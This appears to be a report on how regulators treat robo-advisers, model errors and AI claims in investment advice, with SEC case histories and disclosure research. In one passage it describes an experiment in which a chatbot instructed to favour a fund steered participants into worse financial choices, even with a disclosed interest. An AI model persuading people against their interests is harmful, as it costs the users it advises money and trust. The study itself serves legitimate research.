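The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) concerns Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that kept part of each client's money in cash. The software apparently worked as designed, but the problem was how Schwab explained the design. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and said the service would seek "optimal" returns.

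Schwab's own analyses showed that, at the same level of risk, the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it at a higher rate than it paid clients. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the real basis for the allocation was "how much money the company wanted to make".

This mattered in a service that advertised no advisory fee or hidden fees. Suppose 10% of the teacher's $200,000 sits in cash earning 0.5% interest, while a bond fund would earn 3%. She gives up $500 a year, the same as a 0.25% advisory fee, but no fee appears on her statement.

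Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million (about $52 million in repaid gains and interest, plus a $135 million penalty). They also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures, advertising and marketing. An engineer who compared the code with a brochure stating the cash percentage would have found no mismatch. To catch this fault, a reviewer would have needed to know who set the percentage and why. If an AI pipeline's prompt contains an instruction that favours some companies, a reviewer would likewise need to know who put it there and why.

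### Betterment's engineers and its compliance staff

Betterment, another large robo-adviser, also offered tax-loss harvesting. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) shows how a correct description can become false. Until January 2016, Betterment's software generally scanned each account for losses on every trading day. To manage the volume of trades, the firm then divided clients into two groups and scanned each group's accounts on alternate days. It did not analyse how the change might affect clients or tell them about it.

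Betterment continued to promise daily scanning in some of its materials until April 2019. When the software made a harvesting trade, the client received an email saying the service worked for them "every day". Betterment also kept publishing hypothetical results that assumed daily scanning.

The SEC also found that Betterment had not disclosed limits on harvesting for clients who combined its own portfolio with one from an outside manager. The software limited harvesting in these cases to avoid wash sales. The SEC found, too, that two coding errors had switched harvesting off for clients who had chosen it. The table uses the SEC's approximate figures, and the last column gives the average loss per account or client.

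| Fault | Accounts or clients that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning on alternate days | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits on combined portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

The coding errors affected the fewest people but cost each of them far more. Betterment learned of one error from a client's question and the other from an investment adviser's. One of the errors had lasted nearly three years, but Betterment's email to affected clients mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018.

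In July 2017, five months after the SEC staff's guidance, Betterment adopted a policy on algorithms that required the chief compliance officer or a delegate to consider whether software changes made a disclosure out of date. But the false statements remained for another 21 months, and until April 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures for communication between the engineers, who knew about the change, and the compliance staff, who reviewed the text. Betterment then introduced an annual review involving both groups and gave engineers guidance on when to consult the legal and compliance departments.

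Betterment paid $9 million into a fund for affected clients, more than twice the roughly $4 million in tax benefits they had lost. The SEC also found that Betterment had changed its client contract without notice. One change, in July 2018, added a disclaimer that Betterment did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses. Betterment expected existing clients to learn of this by checking the website.

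### What carries over to language models

In all four cases, the SEC held the firm responsible for what its software did or for what the firm said about it. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. In its orders against Wealthfront, Hedgeable and Betterment, the SEC applied an existing provision of the Advisers Act that a firm can breach through negligence, without intending to deceive, so an adviser that carelessly misdescribes a language model can breach it too.

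The requirement that a description match the code also carries over, but it is harder to meet. Suppose the brokerage group tells clients that its app never recommends putting more than 10% of their savings into one company. If the group enforces this only through an instruction to the model, and the model fails to follow it in three of 1,000 test conversations, the claim is false. At that rate, 50,000 conversations a month would produce about 150 such recommendations. The group could add ordinary software that blocks them, or it could publish the failure rate instead of saying "never".

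Betterment's experience also suggests that someone should check the disclosures whenever the system changes. When a supplier replaces a rented model, the people who know about the change may not work for the firm. The firm could wait to switch to a new version until its engineers have repeated the tests and its compliance staff have compared the results with the published description.

### What cannot be described in the same way

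The table shows how the main items in the 2017 guidance apply to the teacher's fictional robo-adviser and to an app that uses a language model to choose her investments.

| What to describe | Robo-adviser with fixed rules | App in which a language model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm does | Invests 100 minus her age, in percent, in shares | Reads her answers and writes a recommendation; the firm can't state the rule |
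| Assumptions and limits | Age alone determines risk | Partly known from tests, and only for the kinds of case the firm tested |
| Overrides | Trading stops in a crash | The firm can block an answer only if it recognises the answer as bad |
| Human involvement | Staff oversee the software, not each account | The firm can describe this just as fully |
| Third parties | Who wrote the code and what they earn | The firm can name the supplier but may know little about the model's training |
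| Use of her answers | Only her age matters | Anything she types may affect the advice, including her choice of words |

The robo-adviser column describes what firms could do, not what they always did. Betterment could have described its rules accurately, but it described them wrongly for three years. The error was clear once someone compared the rules with the text. With a language model, even an honest and careful firm can't produce a complete description to compare. It can describe the instructions, the data, the checks and the test results. From these the teacher can learn how the app usually behaves, but not how it will answer her next question.

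A firm can reduce this problem by using fixed rules to choose the portfolio and the language model only to explain the choice. Most of the 2017 guidance would then apply to the choice as it did before. But the conversation could still affect the result. If the teacher read in the model's explanation that shares always recover, she might go back and claim a greater tolerance for risk, and she would then get a riskier portfolio under the fixed rules. The firm would therefore have to test the explanations as well as the rules.

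Compensating clients would also be harder with a language model than with a robo-adviser. A coding error in a robo-adviser affects every account of a certain type in the same way, so a firm with good records can find the affected clients and estimate what the correct software would have done. A language model might give bad advice to one client and good advice to another who asked almost the same question. Running the model again might not reproduce the mistake, and there may be no single correct answer from which to calculate a loss. To find everyone who received the bad advice, the firm would need to have kept the conversations and have a way to search them for the error.

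## What have regulators punished?

American regulators have punished firms for claiming to have AI they did not have, for hiding faults in their models, and for replacing human traders with an algorithm without properly telling investors. They have seldom punished a firm just because its analysis was bad. The robo-adviser cases fit the same pattern.

The table lists seven other SEC cases, with amounts in millions of dollars. All the firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

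| Firm and year | What the SEC objected to | Compensation, returned gains and interest | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Concealing a coding error | 216.8 | 27.5 |
| Transamerica companies, 2018 | Using faulty models and concealing the errors | 61.3 | 36.4 |
| BlueCrest, 2020 | Moving its best traders and not properly disclosing their replacement by an algorithm | 132.7 | 37.3 |
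| Delphia, 2024 | False claims about AI | – | 0.225 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | False claims about AI | – | 0.175 |
| Rimar Capital, 2024 | False claims about AI | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Leaving known weaknesses in its models | 165 | 90 |

Firms paid far less for false claims about AI than for faulty models, probably because the firms making the claims were smaller and the losses were harder to identify. Delphia managed only about $7 million for 29,000 retail accounts (about $240 per account), according to SEC Actions' *This Week In Securities Litigation (Week of March 25, 2024)* (2024).

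### Claims about AI that were not true

In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced cases against Delphia and Global Predictions. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) describes them as the SEC's first explicit AI-related actions against investment advisers.

Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI and machine learning to analyse its clients' data and pick investments. Delphia had algorithms for managing portfolios, but SEC Actions explains that the firm never collected the client data it had planned to feed into them. The brokerage group could make the same kind of false claim by saying that its pipeline "learns from every filing Northmere has published" when the software retrieves only the latest annual report.

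SEC examiners looked into Delphia's claims years before the settlement. According to Mayer Brown, Delphia admitted in July 2021 that it did not have the algorithm it had claimed to have. Delphia's misleading statements continued into 2023, according to the SEC.

Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". It also claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting when it did not. Its client contract included an impermissible hedge clause, a term that tries to limit the adviser's liability. That finding is relevant to any adviser who wants to add "AI can make mistakes, and we accept no responsibility for them" to a client contract.

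In October 2024, the SEC found that Rimar Capital had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors with false claims, including some about an AI-driven platform for trading shares and other assets. The chief executive paid a $250,000 penalty and a board member paid $60,000.

The SEC applies the same approach to public companies. In January 2025 it settled with Presto, which had misdescribed how much of the work the AI did in the drive-through ordering system it sold to restaurants. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for January 2025* (2025) reports that Presto paid no penalty because of its cooperation, corrections and poor finances.

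More recent cases include outright fraud in which AI serves mainly to attract investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC lawsuit against two shell entities that allegedly impersonated advisers from well-known firms in WhatsApp groups. They allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors, partly by promoting nonexistent AI trading signals. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts the losses from fake AI trading schemes at more than $15 million.

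Fraudsters also misuse disclosure documents. In August 2026 the SEC (2026) charged 38 entities with filing false Forms ADV to pass themselves off as legitimate American advisers. A form can appear on the SEC's website without anyone having verified its contents, though an investor who finds it there may assume that the SEC has checked it.

These frauds are weak evidence of how the SEC would treat a real bank's AI-generated report, because inventing a trading platform to steal money is illegal whatever technology the thief advertises. The cases against Delphia and Global Predictions are more useful precedents because both firms were registered advisers with real clients.

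### AXA Rosenberg's conversion error

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a computer model that made investment decisions with little human involvement. One part assessed companies' earnings and valuations, another measured risk, and a third, the optimiser, balanced the two to recommend a portfolio.

The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes a coding error in the firm's investment model. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk component, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimiser. Some of the risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code did not convert the decimals as it should have. A risk of 5% sent as 0.05 would look a hundred times smaller than the same risk sent as 5. As a result, the model gave too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as a slump in one industry.

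Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and the firm's simulations did not reveal the error. An employee found it in late June 2009 while testing the next version of the model, and proposed fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet and leave the error until the new version was ready.

Clients were already complaining that their portfolios were too exposed to particular industries, which the error had partly caused. In July 2009 the firm told one client that market volatility explained the poor results. In October a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By then the firm had corrected the American portfolios without telling their owners.

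The chief executive learned of the error in late November 2009, and clients learned of it in April 2010, more than nine months after it was discovered. The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and caused $216.8 million in losses, about $357,000 per affected portfolio. The firm repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry.

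The SEC (2012) called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative model. Besides punishing the concealment, the order found that AXA Rosenberg's research company had broken the rule on compliance procedures, because it had not controlled the quality of its code well enough to ensure that the model worked as clients had been told.

### Transamerica's untested models

The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors Relating to Errors* (2018) describes models built by one inexperienced junior analyst at Aegon USA Investment Management, a Transamerica affiliate. Investors put billions of dollars into funds and strategies that relied on the models. Garver and Frumkin (2018) report that neither the analyst nor the firm checked the models' accuracy before using them.

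Numerous errors in the models affected 15 investment products between July 2011 and June 2015, according to *SEC orders asset manager to pay $97m over 'faulty' models* (Wenik, 2018). The firm discovered some of the errors in the summer of 2013 and stopped using one of the models that September. It did not tell investors about the errors or the change.

Two executives also paid penalties. Bradley Beman, the former global chief investment officer, paid $65,000 after the SEC found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the models worked as intended. Kevin Giles, another former executive, paid $25,000 for contributing to the firm's compliance failures. Regulators could similarly ask the manager of an AI research department what tests the pipeline passed before launch and who was responsible for them.

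Garver and Frumkin point out that Transamerica never disclosed the analyst's inexperience. A bank that conceals a language model's role in its research does something partly similar, since investors don't know who or what did the work. But Transamerica's models were also untested and full of errors, so the case does not establish that a firm must disclose who wrote a model that works.

### Two Sigma's unlocked models

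Two Sigma, a New York firm, also relies heavily on computer models. The SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma employees had identified weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, staff could change settings in models already in use without proper controls. One employee altered more than a dozen models without permission, which led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

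Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts, and its two advisory companies each paid a $45 million penalty. In a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, the firm emphasised that it had reported the problem itself in 2023.

The Two Sigma case differs from AXA Rosenberg because the main charge was that the firm had left a known weakness in place, in breach of its fiduciary duty. It therefore comes closer to a penalty for bad work. But the SEC only had to show that the firm knew about the weakness and took more than four years to deal with it. It did not have to decide whether any model's forecast was reasonable.

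An AI pipeline has many settings of this kind. Adding one sentence to a prompt could turn Northmere's "hold" into a "buy", so the brokerage group should control who can edit prompts as strictly as it controls who can edit code.

### BlueCrest's missing traders

BlueCrest, a hedge fund manager, ran a flagship fund for outside clients. In 2011 it created a second fund to invest its own partners' and employees' money, and over the next few years it moved many of the flagship fund's best traders there. BlueCrest replaced some of them in the flagship fund with an algorithm.

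The SEC found in December 2020 that BlueCrest had not adequately disclosed the second fund, the traders' move or the use of the algorithm. The algorithm made much less profit than the human traders, and its results were more volatile. BlueCrest also kept more of the performance fees on the algorithm's trading because it did not have to share them with a trader.

The brokerage group would do something similar if it moved its best analysts to a desk that invests the group's own money and used the pipeline to write the Northmere notes for clients. It would be worse if the group kept advertising its "award-winning research team".

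BlueCrest is the strongest precedent for requiring a firm to disclose that a machine has replaced a person. But the firm had a serious conflict of interest and knew that the algorithm performed worse, so the case does not show that a firm with no such conflict must disclose a switch to software that performs just as well.

### Research disclosures and cases outside the United States

Regulators have also punished firms for omitting conflicts of interest that they were required to disclose in research reports. In 2012 FINRA fined Citigroup $725,000 for omissions that included the bank's role in managing some companies' share offerings. FINRA did not have to show that any of Citigroup's ratings were wrong. It blamed the omissions mainly on technical faults in the database the bank used to produce its disclosures. A bank that automates its disclosures can repeat a mistake in thousands of reports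 at once.

In Britain, the FCA pursued BlueCrest over the same conflict of interest. In 2025, after a long legal dispute, BlueCrest agreed to pay investors about $101 million. This case was also about how a firm treated its clients, and the FCA did not have to prove that using an algorithm was unreasonable.

In 2018 ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for publishing research reports that included opinions on whether borrowers would repay their debts. These opinions legally counted as credit ratings, which the banks were not authorised to issue. An appeal board agreed that the banks had broken the rules but cancelled the fines because it found that they had not been negligent. An AI pipeline that adds a credit opinion to a share report could break the same rules without anyone at the bank intending it.

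In 2020 ESMA fined Scope, a German rating agency, €640,000, partly for not consistently applying its own published method when rating certain bonds. ESMA could compare the ratings with the method without deciding whether the bonds were good investments. A regulator could similarly check a research note that claims to apply the same valuation method to every pump maker.

SEBI, India's securities regulator, has focused on people who give advice without registering. In October 2023 it acted against a social media personality who had sold share tips as educational courses, and ordered about 170 million rupees of the proceeds to be set aside. An AI company that sold stock tips as "education" in India could expect SEBI to treat them as unregistered advice too.

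### How the cases come to light

At least two of the American cases involved SEC examiners. Delphia made its admission to them, and AXA Rosenberg told the SEC about its coding error at the end of the first day of an examination, more than nine months after discovering it. In both cases, clients could not have discovered the problem by reading the firm's disclosures.

The SEC examines only a minority of registered advisers each year, about 16% in fiscal 2021. At that rate, an adviser would go more than six years between examinations on average, although the SEC examines firms it considers risky more often. An adviser could replace the language model in its research pipeline several times in that period.

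Insiders are another important source of evidence. The SEC took no action against a former AXA Rosenberg executive who helped its investigation, saying the executive's close knowledge of the models had been valuable. It also found that Two Sigma had broken a rule protecting whistleblowers. An AI research department may have fewer employees who understand how a report was made, and so fewer potential witnesses.

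The SEC is also filing fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a 40% drop in two years. The SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees over the same period, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. But the SEC is using more AI, and WilmerHale expects a new office to help it spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster.

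### What the enforcement director said in autumn 2026

*US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports an interview with David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026. Woodcock said the SEC was examining what AI companies tell their investors, at a time of growing concern about an AI bubble. He said he did not want to obstruct innovation, but that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to disclose material information.

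Woodcock also warned that AI has made scams cheaper and easier to produce, and that brokers need procedures to protect retail investors from them. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* says the SEC is interested in two types of fraud: using AI to deceive people on social media, and failing to properly disclose a company's use of AI.

Both types involve deception, so a bank that honestly publishes a poor AI-generated report fits neither. WilmerHale lists Woodcock's wider priorities as fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, misconduct in financial reporting and abuses of investors' trust.

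Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that this approach, which puts fraud ahead of technical violations, has sharply reduced enforcement and departs from decades of practice. The criticism matters for AI because many of the relevant rules, such as those requiring tests and records, are meant to stop a bad report before anyone loses money. Firms may take these rules less seriously if they expect penalties only after a fraud.

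The SEC still pursues such cases. WilmerHale notes that it continues to enforce Regulation Best Interest and rules on protecting customers' assets and data. *By creating a new AI and exams position* (Nicodemus, 2026) suggests that a new SEC post covering AI and examinations could lead to stricter enforcement of the rule on advisers' marketing.

### Why is bad analysis seldom punished?

Part of the explanation is that a false statement of fact can break the law even if the firm was only careless, but an investment forecast is mostly opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how they formed it. A reader who sees "we believe Northmere is worth $52" may reasonably assume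 that someone at the brokerage group investigated the company.

Suppose the pipeline included a one-off profit from selling a factory in Northmere's regular earnings. The correct forecast is $2.20 per share instead of $2.60, so the target should be $44 instead of $52. If the group had tested the pipeline properly and corrected the note as soon as it found the error, a regulator would have little reason to punish it. But if the group knew about the error and told clients the shares had missed the target because of weak markets, it would be repeating what AXA Rosenberg did.

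Edward Pittman, a lawyer, argues in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws* (2017) that regulators should be slow to treat errors in models as violations. He writes that a model is a form of research, that all research contains mistakes, and that managers who use models should not face stricter standards than those who use traditional analysis. He adds that firms should not have to disclose most model errors. Pittman and his former law firm have represented AXA Rosenberg, although he writes that the firm did not review the article.

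His comparison works well for matters of judgement, such as whether a multiple of 20 is too high. It works less well for AXA Rosenberg's error, which largely disabled a feature the firm was still advertising to clients. The SEC also did not need to hold the firm liable for every mistake, because it found that managers had hidden this one.

But the law does not excuse all bad analysis. An adviser owes clients a duty of care, and FINRA requires firms to have procedures to ensure their ratings have a reasonable basis. A regulator could use these duties against a bank that publishes whatever its pipeline produces, but the case would be hard to prove. If Northmere's shares fall to $30, the forecast might have been careless, or an unexpected recession might be to blame, and the group could probably find an expert who considers 20 a reasonable multiple.

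The faults the SEC has punished were much easier to establish because they came down to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a risk figure had been converted to a percentage or whether an adviser had an algorithm that used client data. Investigators could compare what the firm said or intended with what its software did, and emails showed who knew about the difference.

It is unclear from the published cases how much of the pattern comes from the law and how much from problems of proof, because investigations that end without a charge usually stay private. Sanjay Wadhwa, a former acting enforcement director, spoke of "countless investigations" that may have ended without a case for evidentiary or other reasons, according to Gibson Dunn (2025). Some of them may have concerned bad analysis. The SEC's priorities may also explain part of the pattern, and its recent emphasis on fraud makes it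 more likely that weak but honest research will go unpunished.

AI could make some of these cases easier to prove. A human analyst asked to value Northmere 100 times would remember the previous attempts, but an investigator can run an AI pipeline afresh each time if the firm has kept the model, the prompts and the documents. If only ten of the 100 runs supported the published "buy" and no analyst had reviewed the rating, the firm would struggle to show that it had a reasonable basis. Investigators might also find from the logs that nobody opened the draft before publication.

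The same evidence could help a careful firm show that the wrong $52 target was an honest mistake. Without the model and the logs, neither side would have that evidence, and the regulator might be able to prove only poor record-keeping.

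## Does disclosure help the reader?

Disclosure helps a reader only if the firm discloses the fact, the reader notices it, and the reader then makes a better decision. The evidence is discouraging at each step. Only about a quarter of American advisers' brochures describe any use of AI, and many investors never receive a brochure. In experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest often fails to protect people and can make the advice worse.

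### What advisers' brochures say about AI

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) made the most careful count in *AI use and risk disclosure by investment advisers*. They divided 16,223 SEC-registered advisers into eight groups, by four size bands and by whether they advised private funds or ordinary clients, and picked 50 firms at random from each group. Eleven of the 400 firms did not have to file a brochure and one firm's brochure was unreadable, which left 388.

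GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied five labels to the brochures and had to quote the text that supported each one. A brochure could receive several labels.

| Label | Brochures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the investment process | 71 | 18.3% |
| AI in operations or client service | 26 | 6.7% |
| AI as a risk | 107 | 27.6% |
| A statement that the firm does not use AI | 8 | 2.1% |
| A named AI supplier or product | 21 | 5.4% |

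Counting the first, second and last labels together, 92 brochures (23.7%) disclosed some use of AI. Thirty brochures mentioned AI as a risk without disclosing any use, while only 15 disclosed use without mentioning risk. A client is therefore slightly more likely to read a warning about AI than a description of how their own adviser uses it.

Chincholikar and Chawla checked GPT-4o's labels in two ways. Claude, a model from a different company, relabelled 180 of the brochures without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and two people checked 158 cases, including some from firms' websites. The human coders agreed with about 76% of GPT-4o's findings that a brochure disclosed AI use, and GPT-4o found about 81% of the disclosures that the humans identified. The overall percentage is therefore more reliable than the label on any one firm. The human coders read only passages that a keyword search had selected,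 so everyone could have missed a disclosure in unusual wording.

Large firms disclose AI use far more often than small ones. The share of brochures that disclosed it was 10.4% in the smallest size group and 43.8% in the largest. Among advisers to ordinary clients, the shares were 8.7% and 30.4%. In Green (2026), *What 388 Form ADV brochures reveal about how RIAs disclose AI*, Chincholikar suggests that large firms have bigger compliance teams that understand their own processes better. Chawla adds that the data do not show small firms using AI without reporting it.

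The estimate depends as much on the definition as on firm size. It falls to 9.9% if a researcher counts only brochures that use the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and come from advisers to ordinary clients, and rises to 31.7% if the count includes any mention of AI by any adviser, even warnings and denials.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, asked the narrower question of whether advisers say they use AI in investment research or decisions. They used a model to classify the advisers' passages and counted 163 such advisers out of 1,067, or about 15%. But when a second model applied the same rule to the same passages, its agreement with the first was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Part of the disagreement came from a strict check on the second model's quotations, and without that check the score was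 0.52.

Vague brochures probably explain some of the rest. One adviser in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample mentions AI in its "investment, research, operational or decision-support processes". A client can't tell from that whether the firm uses AI to choose her funds or to draft its emails.

### Why the gap to 63% is not a nondisclosure rate

Schwab's *2026 RIA & AI Research Study* (2026) found that 63% of advisers use AI. Chincholikar and Chawla explain why subtracting 23.7% from that figure does not show that 39% of firms use AI secretly.

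The survey covered any use of AI, and Schwab reports that most of that use is for administrative tasks such as taking notes and drafting emails. An adviser who uses a model to summarise meetings can truthfully answer "yes" to the survey and reasonably leave the tool out of the brochure. Conversely, a fund manager may describe a statistical trading model in its brochure but not think of it as AI when answering a survey.

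The two figures also come from different firms at different times. Schwab surveyed 533 firms that keep client assets with it, in October 2025, while Chincholikar and Chawla collected brochures in 2026 from a sample that included many private-fund advisers. To measure nondisclosure, a researcher would have to find out how each firm uses AI, decide which uses are material, and check whether the firm's brochure discloses them.

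Chincholikar and Chawla also searched the 388 brochures for AI-washing, looking for language similar to seven types of claim from the SEC's orders against Delphia and Global Predictions. The search flagged five brochures. Two were false matches, and three described real AI activities with some context or a warning. None looked like the unsupported promotion in the SEC's cases.

This is mildly reassuring about how firms write their brochures, but it is little evidence that the claims are true. The researchers did not test how many bad claims their search would miss, and it would miss a modest, well-written sentence about a model that does not exist. They found similar language on less than 1% of the firms' websites, but did not examine advertisements or social media, where exaggeration may be more common.

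### Who reads the disclosures?

Among the firms whose websites Chincholikar and Chawla also studied, the median brochure had 62,412 characters, or roughly 10,000 words, which would take about 40 minutes to read. There is little direct evidence on how many clients finish one, but most probably don't.

A disclosure in an adviser's brochure can directly reach only people who deal with an adviser, and many investors never receive a brochure. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a national survey of American adults who had looked for financial guidance in the previous year. Of these, 73% had searched the internet, 32% had consulted a professional and 18% had used an AI tool.

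Readers who do notice a conflict may not believe it affects their own adviser. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes medical research in which many patients accepted that conflicts affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected. Readers also have to work out how much difference the conflict made. If the retired teacher learns that the brokerage group hopes to manage Northmere's share sale, she still doesn't know whether to take $2 or $12 off the $52 price target.

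People increasingly use software to read for them, and it can miss disclosures too. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) checked the financial advisory firms that language models recommended against the disciplinary records that firms must report on Form ADV. Without web search, 39.4% of the recommended firms had a record, compared with 5.1% of all firms. Much of the difference arose because the models recommended large firms more often, and large firms have more records. But even among firms with more than 100 employees, 64.0% of those recommended had a record, compared with 22.6% of all such firms.

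The pattern reversed when the models could search the web. Public disclosures may therefore be more useful to a client with a good AI tool than to one who has to read the forms herself, provided the tool looks them up.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The best-known evidence against relying on it comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In that experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with advice from another person, and earned more for accurate answers. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was too high.

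When the advisers had to disclose this conflict, their advice became more biased. The estimators discounted it, but not by enough. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel less obliged to be careful once the client has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate to make up for the client's likely discount. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

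An invented version of the Northmere note shows how disclosure can harm a reader. Suppose an analyst thinks the shares are worth $44 but publishes a target of $52 to please the bankers. If the analyst has to disclose the conflict, they raise the target to $56. A reader who subtracts $2 to allow for the conflict then believes $54, which is further from $44 than the $52 published without disclosure.

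Later experiments found that clients may feel pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that the pressure weakens when clients can decline in private. This may be one advantage of automated advice, since a client can reject an app's advice without seeming to accuse anyone.

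Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias in advice. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and clients learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found it when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. For example, Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In the original experiment the range was wide, so a biased adviser could plausibly claim to be sincere. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the reply fits investment research well. If Northmere's shares never reach $52, the analyst can blame a recession and may honestly believe that was the reason.

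Reputation does not always help either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. A language model earns no commission, and nobody has shown that a disclosure makes its advice more biased in the same way. But people write its instructions, and a manager who knows that every note carries a warning might feel freer to approve a prompt that favours banking clients.

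### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether a disclosed interest protects people from a persuasive chatbot. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and took 3%.

Which fund was better depended only on how much the participant invested each period. Before any growth, the first fund left someone investing 50 units with (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units, and the second left them with (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone investing 100 units, the second was better, leaving 91.2 units against 89.2. Both funds tracked the same index, so market movements didn't change which was better, and every choice had a right answer, which is rare in research on financial advice.

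The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to promote one of the funds at random. Some participants used a neutral chatbot. Others used one presented as their bank's, and learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. A third group took advice from people and was told that these advisers could earn a commission. The table shows how many participants chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose it.

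| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person who reported working as a financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The disclosure made no measurable difference to the chatbot's influence. The chatbot also misled people who understood the task. Among participants who invested enough for the second fund to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the wrong fund.

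However, the disclosure in this experiment was weak because participants did not learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was. It resembled the standard statement that SIFMA wants for research, that a firm "may" do business with a company. A more detailed disclosure, such as "The bank earns £2.50 if you choose the second fund", might have worked better, but this is not certain. Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored products and an explicit sponsorship label did not significantly reduce the effect.

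People resisted the neutral chatbot's bad advice somewhat more than its good advice, but not nearly enough. Its good advice corrected about 65% of the mistakes they would otherwise have made, and its bad advice turned about 46% of the choices they would otherwise have got right into mistakes. They rated their satisfaction with it at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

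### What an AI label changes

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust AI advice less. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) reports four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who responded less to a forecast when the analyst had used AI. These results are now mainly of historical interest because far more people have used such tools since then. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) compares recommendations from ChatGPT and a financial professional in three experiments with 1,176 participants. Participants were more likely to follow ChatGPT, according to Greubel and colleagues.

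Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested customers of a large German savings bank. The researchers built a model that gave advice on investing in personal loans, and gave bankers the final say over its advice. The bankers changed the advice but did not lower its average quality. Customers followed the joint advice more than advice from the AI alone, especially for risky loans.

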